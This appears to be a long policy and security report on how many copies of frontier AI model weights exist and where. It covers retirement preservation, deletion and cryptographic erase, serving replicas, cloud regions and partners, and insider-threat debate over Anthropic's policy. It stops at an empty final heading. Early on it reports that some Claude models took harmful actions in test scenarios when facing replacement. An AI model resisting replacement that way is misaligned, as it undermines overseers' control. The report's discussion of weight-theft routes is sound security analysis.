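In the same announcement, of 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This is the clearest public promise on the subject. Anthropic wanted to be able to bring old models back for users who valued them and for researchers who wanted to compare them with newer ones. It also had a safety reason. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they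 faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hoped that gentler retirement would make this less likely. Its most speculative reason was that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. The company also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep the record with the weights.

By early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 20 retired versions, from Claude 1.0 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each were as large as the 4-terabyte example, which the early ones probably are not, one copy of each would take up 80 terabytes. That would fit on a few dozen ordinary drives, which supports Anthropic's description of the commitment as low-cost. The commitment applies to models "moving forward", so it may not cover those that Anthropic had already retired, such as Claude 1.0. It doesn't specify how many copies Anthropic will keep or where.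 It also doesn't mention base models, unreleased variants or intermediate checkpoints, so Anthropic remains free to delete them.

Anthropic has since gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its website and, on request, through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such promise for other models, though it describes the step as progress towards preserving models more widely. Opus 3 is therefore still loaded on chips despite its retirement. Other retired models may be too, because Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed Claude service set their own retirement dates. A date on Anthropic's list shows when the company's own platforms stop accepting requests, which can differ from when the last copy is unloaded.

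There is much less to report about other developers. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi wrote that Anthropic's first steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post by a long-term user on OpenAI's developer forum, asked whether the company preserves GPT-4o's weights after deprecation, even in cold storage, or permanently deletes them. The question suggests that any policy was not widely known.

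A promise to preserve weights affects security more through how long copies must be kept than through how many are required. A single encrypted, offline archive would satisfy Anthropic's commitment, but the company also hopes to make past models available again, which is a reason to keep them somewhere easier to load. Old models become less valuable to thieves as better ones become freely available. Claude 1.0 would be of little use to anyone who can download a current open-weight model, but the commitment also covers the most capable models Anthropic has released.

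### How deletion works

When a user deletes a file on an ordinary disk, the system removes the record of where the data are and marks the space as free. The data stay until something overwrites them, and recovery software can often find them.

Files in cloud storage can survive deletion in more ways. If versioning is on, a delete command usually hides the current version and keeps the earlier ones. A snapshot preserves the state of a disk at one moment, and the system cannot reuse the space holding that data until the snapshot is deleted. Some backup systems block all deletions for a fixed period to protect against ransomware. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-88*, a compliance guide, lists snapshots and backups among the copies that may persist after a customer deletes a file. To remove the file, an administrator must delete every version, snapshot and backup and then wait for the provider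 to reuse or erase the drives.

A much quicker way to make stored weights unreadable is to destroy the encryption key. Typically, one key encrypts the weights and a second, the wrapping key, encrypts the first. The file cannot be read without both keys, wherever its pieces are stored. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a July draft for the US standards agency NIST, calls destroying the key cryptographic erase and says it takes a fraction of a second. It adds that this may be the only viable option for cloud storage, because customers cannot access the physical drives.

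Deleting weights by destroying their encryption key works only if the developer encrypted them before storing them, since encrypting a drive later can leave older, readable data behind. The developer must also destroy every copy of the key, including backups and any held by a third party for safekeeping. Destroying a key erases every copy of the weights it protects, so a developer that wants to delete its working files but keep an archive needs a separate key for the archive.

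For the drives themselves, the draft sets out three levels of treatment:

| Method | What it involves | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting the data or resetting the device through its normal controls | Stops only simple recovery; can miss parts of a flash drive |
| Purge | Built-in erase commands, cryptographic erase or, for some magnetic drives, a strong magnetic field | Should defeat laboratory recovery, but depends on the maker's commands working |
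| Destroy | Melting, burning or disintegrating the drive | Impossible for a cloud customer who has no access to the drive |

Flash drives are difficult to clear because they contain more storage than the user can address. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity but the user can address only 900, so data may remain in the other 124 after the user overwrites the rest. It may be impossible to overwrite a damaged drive, as with the drives that locked during Meta's training run.

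Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverising drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data, because modern drives are hard and store data densely. This rule may be stricter than necessary for model weights, since a fragment of a drive would hold only a tiny part of a model, whereas a fragment holding part of a personnel database could expose somebody's records. But frontier weights are so valuable that few developers would want to rely on that argument when they could melt the drive.

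NIST published the final version of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* on 26 September 2025. According to NIST's notice, this version expands the advice on cryptographic erase and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. For other techniques, it refers organisations to the IEEE 2883 standard, National Security Agency specifications or a standard they have approved. NIST writes the guidelines for federal agencies, but private developers can choose to follow them.

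### Copies that deletion cannot reach

Destroying a key has no effect on weights that somebody has already decrypted. A replica that is serving users keeps working until an operator shuts it down, and a quantised file that a researcher saved under another key remains readable. The developer also cannot erase copies on systems it does not control. It can ask a cloud partner or customer to delete their copies and demand written proof, but it cannot make a thief do the same or recall weights that anyone could download.

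Drives can also leave the developer's control. The NIST draft treats a drive exchanged under warranty as outside the organisation's control, so the owner has to erase the drive before returning it or rely on its encryption.

Deletion also depends on knowing where the copies are. The draft assumes that an organisation knows where its information is, and warns that otherwise it will probably lose control of some of the storage media. For each drive, it recommends a certificate that records the serial number, the method used and the person who checked the result. These certificates cover only the drives that a developer knew it had to erase, so it could have one for each of them and still have a forgotten checkpoint on another server.

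## How many copies does it take to serve a model to the public?

A developer can archive a finished model as a single encrypted file, but a busy public service needs many replicas. The servers that run them often keep more copies on disk and in host memory. Closed developers publish little about the size of their serving fleets. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has published enough about its service for outsiders to estimate how many sets of weights it had loaded.

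### How the weights reach the chips

The finished files start in central storage. An operator with servers in several parts of the world will normally copy them to storage in each region, because sending terabytes across an ocean every time a replica starts would be slow. Volcengine's *深度解析:通过 AIBrix 多节点部署 DeepSeek-R1 671B 模型*, a guide from ByteDance's cloud business to running DeepSeek-R1, describes a similar preparatory step, in which engineers download the weights to object storage or a shared file system.

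Each server then reads the weights into its host memory and passes them to its chips, often keeping a cached copy on a local disk. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the time saved by caching, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model of 16.4 gigabytes. With nothing cached, the test server read from a shared network file system at 34.7 megabytes per second, a speed at which the whole model would take about eight minutes to load. It read from local storage at 130 megabytes per second, which would take about two minutes. After the first read, the operating system automatically kept the weights in host memory, and later reads ran at roughly 10 gigabytes per second regardless of where the files were stored.

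Keeping a copy in host memory saves very little startup time if the local disk is fast. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) compared starts from host memory with starts from solid-state drives capable of delivering 25 gigabytes per second, and found that total startup time differed by a factor of only 1.04. Loading the weights took just 7 to 10 per cent of that time, and much of the rest was spent on steps such as compiling code. A security team could probably do without the host-memory copies on machines like these, though the result might differ for a terabyte-sized model.

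A model can have several copies on disk for each copy loaded in the chips. ServerlessLLM, a research system for starting models quickly, keeps checkpoints in several tiers of storage on each server. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) points out that every server still receives and holds its own copy of the weights. If a replica spans four servers and each caches the complete file, the servers hold four disk copies for one loaded copy. The operator can avoid this by having each server cache only its own shards, or by reading from shared storage every time. DeepServe, which the same paper describes, adds copies by loading models into host memory when it predicts that users will want them, so a server may hold weights for a replica that never starts.

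When a replica stops, most of these copies stay where they are. The table shows the usual behaviour, inferred from how the storage works, but operators can configure it differently.

| Location | After the replica stops |
|---|---|
| Central and regional storage | Stays until somebody deletes it |
| Local disk | Stays until the software needs the space or somebody deletes it |
| Host memory | Can stay until the system needs the space or the machine loses power |
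| Chip memory | Software releases the space; traces can last until new data overwrite them |

*Tangram* (2025) proposes leaving the weights in chip memory after a replica shuts down, so that the next replica of the same model could skip loading them. This relies on requests for the same model tending to come close together. Under this design, a chip could hold part of a model even when it isn't serving any users.

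### How many replicas an operator needs

An operator needs enough replicas to handle its busiest period. For one version of a model in one pool of machines, the calculation is:

replicas = peak demand × safety margin ÷ throughput of one replica

The operator rounds the result up to a whole number and raises it to a minimum if that is too few copies for reliable service. The total number of loaded copies is the sum of these numbers across every region, model version and hosting partner.

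Demand and throughput can both be measured in tokens per second. A replica's throughput depends heavily on what users ask of it. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes benchmarks of a 253-billion-parameter Nvidia model on a server with H100 chips. The server produced 5,200 tokens per second with prompts of 500 tokens and answers of 2,000, but only 720 with prompts of 5,000 and answers of 500. If an operator's customers switched from short questions to long documents, it could need about seven times as many replicas to produce the same amount of text.

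Operators keep a safety margin because new replicas take time to start. *InstantInfer* (2026) measured startup times of about 50 seconds for models under 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. If demand for one of the largest models jumps, users have to wait about five minutes for more capacity unless spare replicas are already running. A careful operator also runs at least two replicas, because with only one, a crash takes the service down until that replica has restarted.

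Updates can also temporarily raise the number of copies. When the developer changes the weights, a replica has to reload the entire model, and an operator that wants no interruption will start replicas of the new version before stopping the old ones.

### Why splitting demand adds copies

Suppose worldwide demand for a model peaks at 100,000 tokens per second, each replica handles 5,000, and the operator wants a 30 per cent margin and at least two replicas per pool. If all the machines form one pool, the operator needs 100,000 × 1.3 ÷ 5,000 = 26 replicas. The table shows the same demand split equally among more and more pools.

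| Arrangement | Replicas needed per pool | Rounded up, minimum two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pool | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 5 regions | 5.2 | 6 | 30 |
| 20 regions | 1.3 | 2 | 40 |
| 20 regions, 2 partners | 0.65 | 2 | 80 |
| 20 regions, 2 partners, 2 versions | 0.325 | 2 | 160 |

The number of copies grows sixfold even though use of the model does not increase. The increase comes from rounding in the first three rows and from the minimum in the last two.

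The equal split also doesn't account for regions being busy at different hours. If each of the five regions peaked at 30,000 tokens per second, but at different times, the worldwide peak could still be 100,000. Each region would need 30,000 × 1.3 ÷ 5,000 = 7.8 replicas, rounded up to 8, for a total of 40 instead of 30. In a single pool, machines that would sit idle during the European night could serve users in Asia.

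Splitting matters much less for a very popular model. With a hundred times the demand, one pool would need 2,600 replicas, and the 80 pools in the last row would need 33 each, or 2,640 in total, which is 1.5 per cent more. Extra regions and partners therefore raise the number of copies proportionally most for lightly used models, such as old versions that a few customers still depend on. They increase the number of places that hold a copy however popular the model is, and the number of places may matter more for security than the number of replicas.

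### DeepSeek's service in February 2025

DeepSeek's *Day 6* describes how the company served two models, V3 and R1, over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025. The models have different weights but the same architecture, which has 671 billion parameters according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Both ran on servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each.

Each request passed through two groups of servers. The first processed the prompt (prefill), and the second generated the answer one token at a time (decoding). The two stages work best with different layouts, so DeepSeek gave each its own units, and every unit held a full set of weights. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the same unit sizes. The last three rows of the table are derived from DeepSeek's figures.

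| | Prompt processing | Answer generation |
|---|---|---|
| Servers per unit | 4 | 18 |
| Tokens in 24 hours | 608 billion | 168 billion |
| Tokens per second per server | 73,700 | 14,800 |
| Average tokens per second | 7.04 million | 1.94 million |
| Average servers in use | about 95 | about 131 |
| Average full sets of weights | about 24 | about 7 |

DeepSeek therefore had about 31 full sets loaded on average, split between the two models in proportions it did not publish. The derived server counts add up to 227, almost exactly DeepSeek's reported average of 226.75. This is weak independent confirmation, because DeepSeek may have calculated the rates per server from the same totals. But it does show that the rates are whole-day averages, not top speeds, as the derivation requires.

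The number at the busiest moment is less certain. DeepSeek used up to 278 servers at once but did not say how it divided them between the two stages. If every server belonged to a complete unit, the smallest possible number of sets comes from making as many large units as possible:

15 × 18 + 2 × 4 = 278 servers, holding 15 + 2 = 17 full sets

The largest number comes from having only one large unit:

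1 × 18 + 65 × 4 = 278 servers, holding 1 + 65 = 66 full sets

Neither extreme is a sensible way to run the service, since one stage would hold up the other. A better guess is about 38 sets, which comes from scaling the average day's proportions up to 278 servers.

Counting full sets also takes some care because some parts of the model appear many times within one unit. V3 and R1 have 256 specialised experts in each layer that uses them, plus a shared expert that handles every token. Each prompt-processing chip holds nine of the specialised experts and each answer-generating chip holds two, so both kinds of unit have 288 places (32 chips × 9 or 144 chips × 2). DeepSeek fills the 32 spare places with duplicates of the busiest experts. It also puts the shared expert and the attention layers, which relate the tokens in a text to one another, on every chip. vLLM-Ascend's *多节点分布式处理(DeepSeek)*,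 documentation for software that runs such models on Huawei chips, recommends a similar split, with attention layers copied to each device and experts divided among them. A DeepSeek answer-generating unit thus had 144 copies of the attention layers but only one copy of most experts, which amounts to one full set plus extra copies of some parts. A thief who took one of its 18 servers would have at most about a sixteenth of the specialised experts.

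None of these figures includes files on disk. If all 278 servers had cached the complete files of both models, there would have been 556 more copies. DeepSeek uses a shared file system, 3FS, to reload checkpoints. If the servers loaded the models from there, they may have needed no local files. DeepSeek also ran fewer serving machines at night and used the spare ones for research and training. Any weights left on those machines' disks would have stayed there during that work.

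### How layout changes the count

DeepSeek could have served the same traffic with a very different number of copies. Two months earlier, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* had described answer-generating units of 40 servers. In units of that size, the average of 131 servers would have held about three copies instead of seven. By contrast, Volcengine's guide describes running R1 on 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. DeepSeek's 278 servers contained 2,224 such chips, enough for 139 copies.

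DeepSeek used large units for efficiency, not to limit the number of copies. Each token needs only eight of the 256 specialised experts in a layer, so an expert is often idle unless many requests share it. Caching also reduced the number of prompt-processing units DeepSeek needed, because it had already processed 56.3 per cent of the input tokens and could fetch the results from disk.

Huawei's cloud service chose a layout with much more duplication. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a DeepSeek deployment on 18 servers with 288 processors, each of which holds one duplicate expert in addition to its original one. The deployment therefore has room for 288 duplicates of the 256 specialised experts. If the duplicates covered every expert, it would contain two full sets, but operators normally choose which experts to duplicate based on how busy they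 are, so it may hold several copies of some and only one of others.

### What chip counts say about closed models

Companies sometimes announce how much computing capacity they have bought, and outside analysts estimate it, but even an exact count of chips would not determine the number of copies. A model the size of R1 runs at 8 bits per weight on one server with eight H200 chips, the default in vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports running R1 at 4 bits on two of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. DeepSeek's answer-generating units each used 144 chips. A fleet of 100,000 chips serving a model of this size could therefore hold about 700 copies or 50,000, depending on the chips and the layout. Announced totals may also include chips used for training, research or serving other models.

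Traffic is a better basis for an estimate. DeepSeek handled about 776 billion tokens a day with 31 sets, or about 25 billion per set. A service with ten times the traffic would need about 310 sets if its model, hardware and mix of requests were similar. For closed models, outsiders usually have to guess at all three, so the estimate gives an order of magnitude at best.

The number of versions on offer is easier to observe. In November 2026, AWS's *Regional availability by models* listed at least 14 versions of Claude that had not reached their end date on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models. Each version needs its own replicas, at least while customers are using it.

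### Regions that hold weights and regions that pass requests on

Cloud companies list many regions (clusters of data centres in one area) where customers can use a model, but the model's weights may not be in all of them. Amazon offers three kinds of access. With in-Region access, Amazon processes the request in the region the customer chose. Geographic access keeps the request within a wider area, such as the United States or the EU, and global access lets Amazon send it to any supported commercial region. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* distinguishes the source region, where a request enters, from the destination regions, where Amazon may process it.

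| Model and cloud service | Regions where customers can request it | Regions with guaranteed local processing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Amazon | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, Microsoft | 28 | None on standard contracts |
| GPT-5.1, Microsoft | 28 | 8 |

The Amazon figures are from November 2026 and the Microsoft ones from June. The four regions for Opus 5.5 are Northern Virginia, London, Melbourne and one of Amazon's two US government regions. If Amazon keeps its promise, each has at least one loaded copy. Any of the other 31 might have one too, so the total is between 4 and 35 Amazon regions. The geographic offers narrow this range slightly, since each of those areas must contain at least one copy. Amazon guaranteed local processing for Claude Fable 5.1 in only one region.

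The number of regions where Microsoft offers a model is weak evidence of how many places hold a copy. In June 2026, Microsoft offered GPT-5.5 in 6 regions under its standard global contract, in 16 under the contract that keeps processing within the US or the EU, and in at least 21 under a global contract for reserved capacity. The places where the model is kept cannot change with the customer's contract. The 16 regions also include one in Norway and one in Switzerland, which are not in the EU, although Microsoft defines its European zone as EU member states. If that definition is accurate, a request that enters through Norway must be processed in another country.

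HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of an article by an Amazon engineer, describes an organisation that needed Amazon to process its requests in London, not just accept them there. The standard European option could have sent them to Frankfurt, Ireland or Paris. The organisation had to use two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, because Amazon offered no newer ones with local processing in London. By November, Amazon had added Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 to its table for London, so at least two more sets of weights are now kept there.

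### Why operators add locations

Distance from users is a fairly weak reason to keep more copies. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a server 10,000 kilometres away adds about a tenth of a second to the round trip. DeepSeek's service produced 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, so a 500-token answer took more than 20 seconds, and few people would notice the extra delay. The delay matters more in a spoken conversation, or when an AI agent sends requests one after another, because 200 such requests would take 20 seconds longer. Google Cloud recommends single-region access to Claude for the quickest responses, and global access for the most capacity at the lowest cost.

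Legal and contractual promises about data give operators a stronger reason to add sites, but only if they cover processing, and many cover only storage. A company can store a customer's conversations in Japan and send each new message to chips in the United States, without keeping a copy of the weights in Japan. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten regions for storage but only three for inference: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates.

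OpenAI has been much slower to guarantee local processing than local storage. It introduced European storage in February 2025 and had expanded to all ten regions by that October, according to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). When VentureBeat covered the wider storage offer, OpenAI still guaranteed local inference only in the United States. It added Europe in January 2026. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reports that local inference has begun in the UAE, and suggests that few markets have enough demand and infrastructure to justify dedicated local chips.

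The Emirati guarantee covers only GPT-5.2, although OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the guarantee started. It doesn't require OpenAI to send its newest weights to the Emirates. To keep its promise, OpenAI must have at least one copy of GPT-5.2's weights loaded there, and probably two or more for reliability, even if local demand would use only part of one replica's capacity.

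Other companies guarantee local processing over broader areas, which lets them pool machines:

- On its own API, Anthropic lets customers restrict inference to the United States or allow it anywhere. Anthropic's *Data residency* sets the price of the US-only option at 1.1 times the standard rate for recent models.
- Microsoft had no European zone for Claude in July 2026, as InfoQ (2026) reported, so European customers could not keep processing within the EU on that service.
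- Microsoft has since opened an Asia-Pacific zone for OpenAI's models, which implies at least one set of weights somewhere in that region.
- Google offers EU-wide and US-wide access to Claude as well as single regions.

A provider that guarantees processing within the EU needs a copy in only one member state, while separate guarantees for all 27 states would require at least 27 copies, or 54 with two replicas each. Anthropic also charges extra for US-only processing, which gives customers a reason to accept global routing unless they firmly need their requests processed in the US. Amazon likewise charges less per token for global access to some models than for access limited to one geographic area.

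## Which cloud companies and compute suppliers hold copies?

Many of the cloud regions where customers can use a model belong to a company other than its developer. A copy loaded there runs on that company's machines, in a building the company guards. What the company can do with the copy depends on the contract and on who administers the software.

In the October 2023 statement mentioned earlier, OpenAI limited its proprietary and unreleased weights to itself and Microsoft. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, dates the statement to 26 October and describes it as a progress report on voluntary commitments OpenAI made that July. The statement described a policy, which OpenAI could change, and the company's circumstances later changed.

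Under terms the two companies announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Six days later, OpenAI and Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract for Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centres, to serve ChatGPT and train new models. Chips need weights in their memory to do either, so the 2023 statement no longer describes whose machines OpenAI's weights are on. It could still be true if "distribute" means giving another organisation files for its own use, since a developer that rents machines hasn't given anyone permission to use what it stores on them. But withholding permission does little to prevent theft, so assessing that risk requires knowing which companies' machines hold the weights. In a February 2025 update on its commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote of investing in safeguards against insider threats to protect its research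 infrastructure, including unreleased weights.

### Four hosting arrangements

The same model can be in one company's data centre under very different terms. The table shows the usual terms, many of them inferred from how such services work, and individual contracts may differ.

| Arrangement | Where the file is | Who controls the keys | Who can make another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer rents machines and runs the model | Developer's account on the supplier's hardware | Developer, often through the supplier's key service | Developer; supplier's staff only by getting around the protections |
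| Cloud company runs the model as its own service | Cloud company's account | Probably the cloud company | Cloud company |
| Partner has a licence to the weights | Partner's systems | Partner | Partner, within the licence |
| Specialist chip company serves the model | Supplier's machines, perhaps in a converted format | Depends on the contract | Whoever runs the serving software |

A developer that rents machines decides which accounts may read its files. It can encrypt those files with a key it manages, but the machine must obtain the key before it can load the model. On an ordinary rented server, the supplier's software runs beneath the developer's to divide the hardware among customers, and it may be able to read the memory of everything above it unless the hardware prevents this. Renting whole machines without this layer, known as bare metal, removes one route of access but makes the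 developer responsible for more of the machine's low-level software. The supplier's technicians still have physical access to the machines. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) added goals on platform security and the physical security of data centres, citing the growth of its own data centres and of its bare-metal deployments.

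When a cloud company runs the model as its own service, the developer gives up more control. Amazon's user guide for Bedrock has described an arrangement in which Amazon keeps a deployment account for each model developer in each region where Bedrock operates. Amazon's Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and developers can't access them. After a developer delivers a model, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software into the accounts. This description doesn't mention weights, but the software needs them to answer requests. Amazon presents the separation as protection for customers, because it keeps developers from reading their prompts. Developers also can't inspect the accounts where their own models run, so they have to rely on Amazon or an auditor to tell them how many copies those accounts hold.

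A licence lets the partner use the weights in its own products. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run until 2032 under the October 2025 terms. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods could end sooner, but the companies expressly excluded model weights, architecture and inference code from that category. The licence alone does not prove that Microsoft holds a copy of the weights, but OpenAI had already named it as a recipient. Each product that Microsoft builds on the models may need its own copies, and OpenAI would have to limit them by contract.

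The role of specialist chip companies is less clear. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model, on chips from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a dinner plate. Hardware this different needs its own arrangement of the weights, which probably means another converted file. If Cerebras's engineers run the serving software, they have much the same power over the weights as Amazon's Bedrock team, but if OpenAI's engineers run it, the arrangement is closer to renting machines. Cursor's use of Fireworks AI, described earlier, is a better-documented case of a supplier with a large role.

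### Matching developers to suppliers

Anthropic has published the fullest list of places where customers can reach its models. Its February 2026 risk report lists four for its main commercial models, and the same four for its older models as a group: Anthropic's own service, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Fine-tuned versions were available only through Anthropic and Bedrock, so Amazon may hold variants that Google and Microsoft do not. The report also lists versions for US national security work in Amazon's classified clouds, which the next section covers with other government sites.

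A cloud company can sell access to a model without holding its weights. When Claude became available on Microsoft's Foundry service in November 2025, Anthropic's documentation said the preview ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, while Azure handled access and billing. Later lists of where Claude is sold do not show whether this has changed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* lists Bedrock, a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry as places where Anthropic plans to offer a new set of safeguards. Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS both carry Amazon's brand, but the brand does not show which company runs the model.

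A guarantee that requests will be processed within a region is much better evidence that a copy of the weights is there, because processing requires a loaded copy. Amazon and Google both offer this guarantee for Claude in some regions, though neither company's guarantee specifies who has the encryption keys.

Rental contracts have the opposite problem, since they identify a site but seldom specify what will run there. *Anthropic's compute week*, a blog post by sensemaker that draws on Anthropic's announcement and Bloomberg, reports that on 6 May 2026 Anthropic signed for all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Within days Bloomberg reported a further $1.8 billion deal with Akamai. Anthropic wanted the capacity to run Claude, so weights have very probably reached Memphis. Much less is known about Akamai's part. SpaceX also develops the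 competing Grok models, and sensemaker notes that its contract with Anthropic includes a reclaim clause. If SpaceX took the machines back, Anthropic would first have to erase its copies, and the erasure problems described earlier would then apply to a site that Anthropic does not own.

Some rented machines may also hold unreleased models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 and wrote that it had no current plans to release it externally (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft therefore don't need a copy to serve their customers. But Anthropic has to run the model somewhere, and a supplier whose machines it rents for internal work could have a copy in its data center.

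Google both develops Gemini and owns a large cloud business, so it can sell Gemini to the public without sending weights to another company, though its research and cloud staff may still work in separate security domains. Apple may be an exception. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Apple's next foundation models would be based on Gemini, while Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and Apple's own Private Cloud Compute servers. If Apple followed that plan, it holds weights derived from Gemini, though these weights may differ from those of any model Google sells.

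| Developer | Company with the machines | Evidence and date | Are weights there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | OpenAI's statement, October 2023; licence terms, October 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Amazon | Contract for ChatGPT and training, November 2025 | Very likely |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | One model released on its chips, February 2026 | Yes, for that model |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Local processing in four regions, November 2026 | Yes, if Amazon keeps its guarantee |
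| Anthropic | Google | Single-region access, 2026 | Yes, if Google keeps its guarantee |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Offered since November 2025 | Offer only; the preview ran on Anthropic's infrastructure |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Rental of a whole site, May 2026 | Very likely |
| Anthropic | Akamai | Reported contract, May 2026 | Unknown |
| Google | Google | Its own cloud service | Yes |
| Google | Apple | Joint announcement, January 2026 | Possibly, for a derived model |

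### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Technicians in a cloud company's data centre have physical access to machines that an outside hacker can reach only over a network. The cloud company may also be a competitor of the AI developer whose weights it holds. Habryka (2025) argued in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that, together, these facts put Anthropic in breach of its own policy.

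The policy was version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. For models that could seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons, the policy required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. Under this standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. The standard did not require the same protection against states that specifically target Anthropic, or against about ten other groups with state-level resources.

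A footnote to the words "internal employees" also excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the promise. The policy defined these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic (2026) dates this exclusion to 14 May 2025 in its log of policy changes. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic narrowed the promise in the same month it began to apply, when *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under the standard.

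Habryka's case has four steps:

1. Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and did not exempt those of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights are in these companies' ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive who ordered a theft could give the company's team almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights, for instance by altering access logs or by redirecting a new copy to a different machine.
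4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka inferred step 2 from the many regions where customers could use Claude, but a region that accepts requests may not hold a copy of the weights. The argument still holds, because a thief needs to steal from only one data centre that has a copy.

Step 4 is easier to challenge. If the weights stay encrypted until they reach a locked-down environment on the chip, and a separate security device releases the key only to approved software, an executive could order someone to open the machine and still not get a usable file. Habryka argued in reply to this kind of defence that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what such protection would require, and that most of the measures were not yet standard in data centres. The limits of confidential computing on Nvidia's current chips partly support his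 argument. Neither side published evidence about the machines that run Claude, so outsiders cannot settle the point.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, replied that the company had extended its ASL-3 protections to all deployment environments, including clouds, without exception, but that he could not discuss specific partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that a cloud company could not extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. This answer relied on Anthropic not having promised to stop such an attacker, rather than on how well it protects its cloud copies, as his first reply had.

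Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, made the second defence directly, writing that the threat was out of scope. He pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support a broad reading. He also argued that people with authorised access form a natural category whoever employs them, because they are hard to stop in similar ways and a company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. Habryka answered that this reading would expand the excluded group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

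In that exchange, Karnofsky was thinking of "access to weights" as permission to reach the weights themselves. The policy refers more broadly to "access to systems that process model weights", and he was not sure why. The difference matters for a technician who can open a server but has no permission to read its files. If only people with permission count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic has promised to stop a corporate espionage team that recruits this technician. If access to the machine is enough, and if another company's employee can be an insider at all, the promise does not cover a team that recruits the technician or any of the many other people with such access whom Anthropic neither hired nor vetted.

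Habryka has the better argument on the wording. The footnote qualifies "internal employees", and a separate clause of the policy requires Anthropic to document how it will meet the standard in partners' environments too. Karnofsky's position on the danger is easier to defend. He did not think these companies had executive-approved teams for stealing from partners, and his main concern at that level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. Habryka did not rate the danger very high either. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think a theft worth attempting within a year. He wrote that he cared less about the theft than about whether the policy meant anything.

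Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording or a revision. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, but in its risk report that month it kept the phrase "systems that process model weights" without saying whether the phrase covers cloud companies' staff. Anthropic still aimed to stop corporate espionage and still left out the strongest attackers, but its reason for leaving them out changed. In May 2025 it expected tests to confirm that its models would add little to these attackers' ability to do harm. By February 2026 it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers would take security investment beyond what it had achieved.

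The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also recommends that, once AI can automate top-level research, developers defend their weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats. If Google, Microsoft and SpaceX joined, the threat model could exclude the theft that Habryka described, even with no change to the machines. No such regime exists yet, and Anthropic has not promised to follow this industry-wide recommendation alone.

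### What Anthropic's August 2026 risk report leaves out of scope

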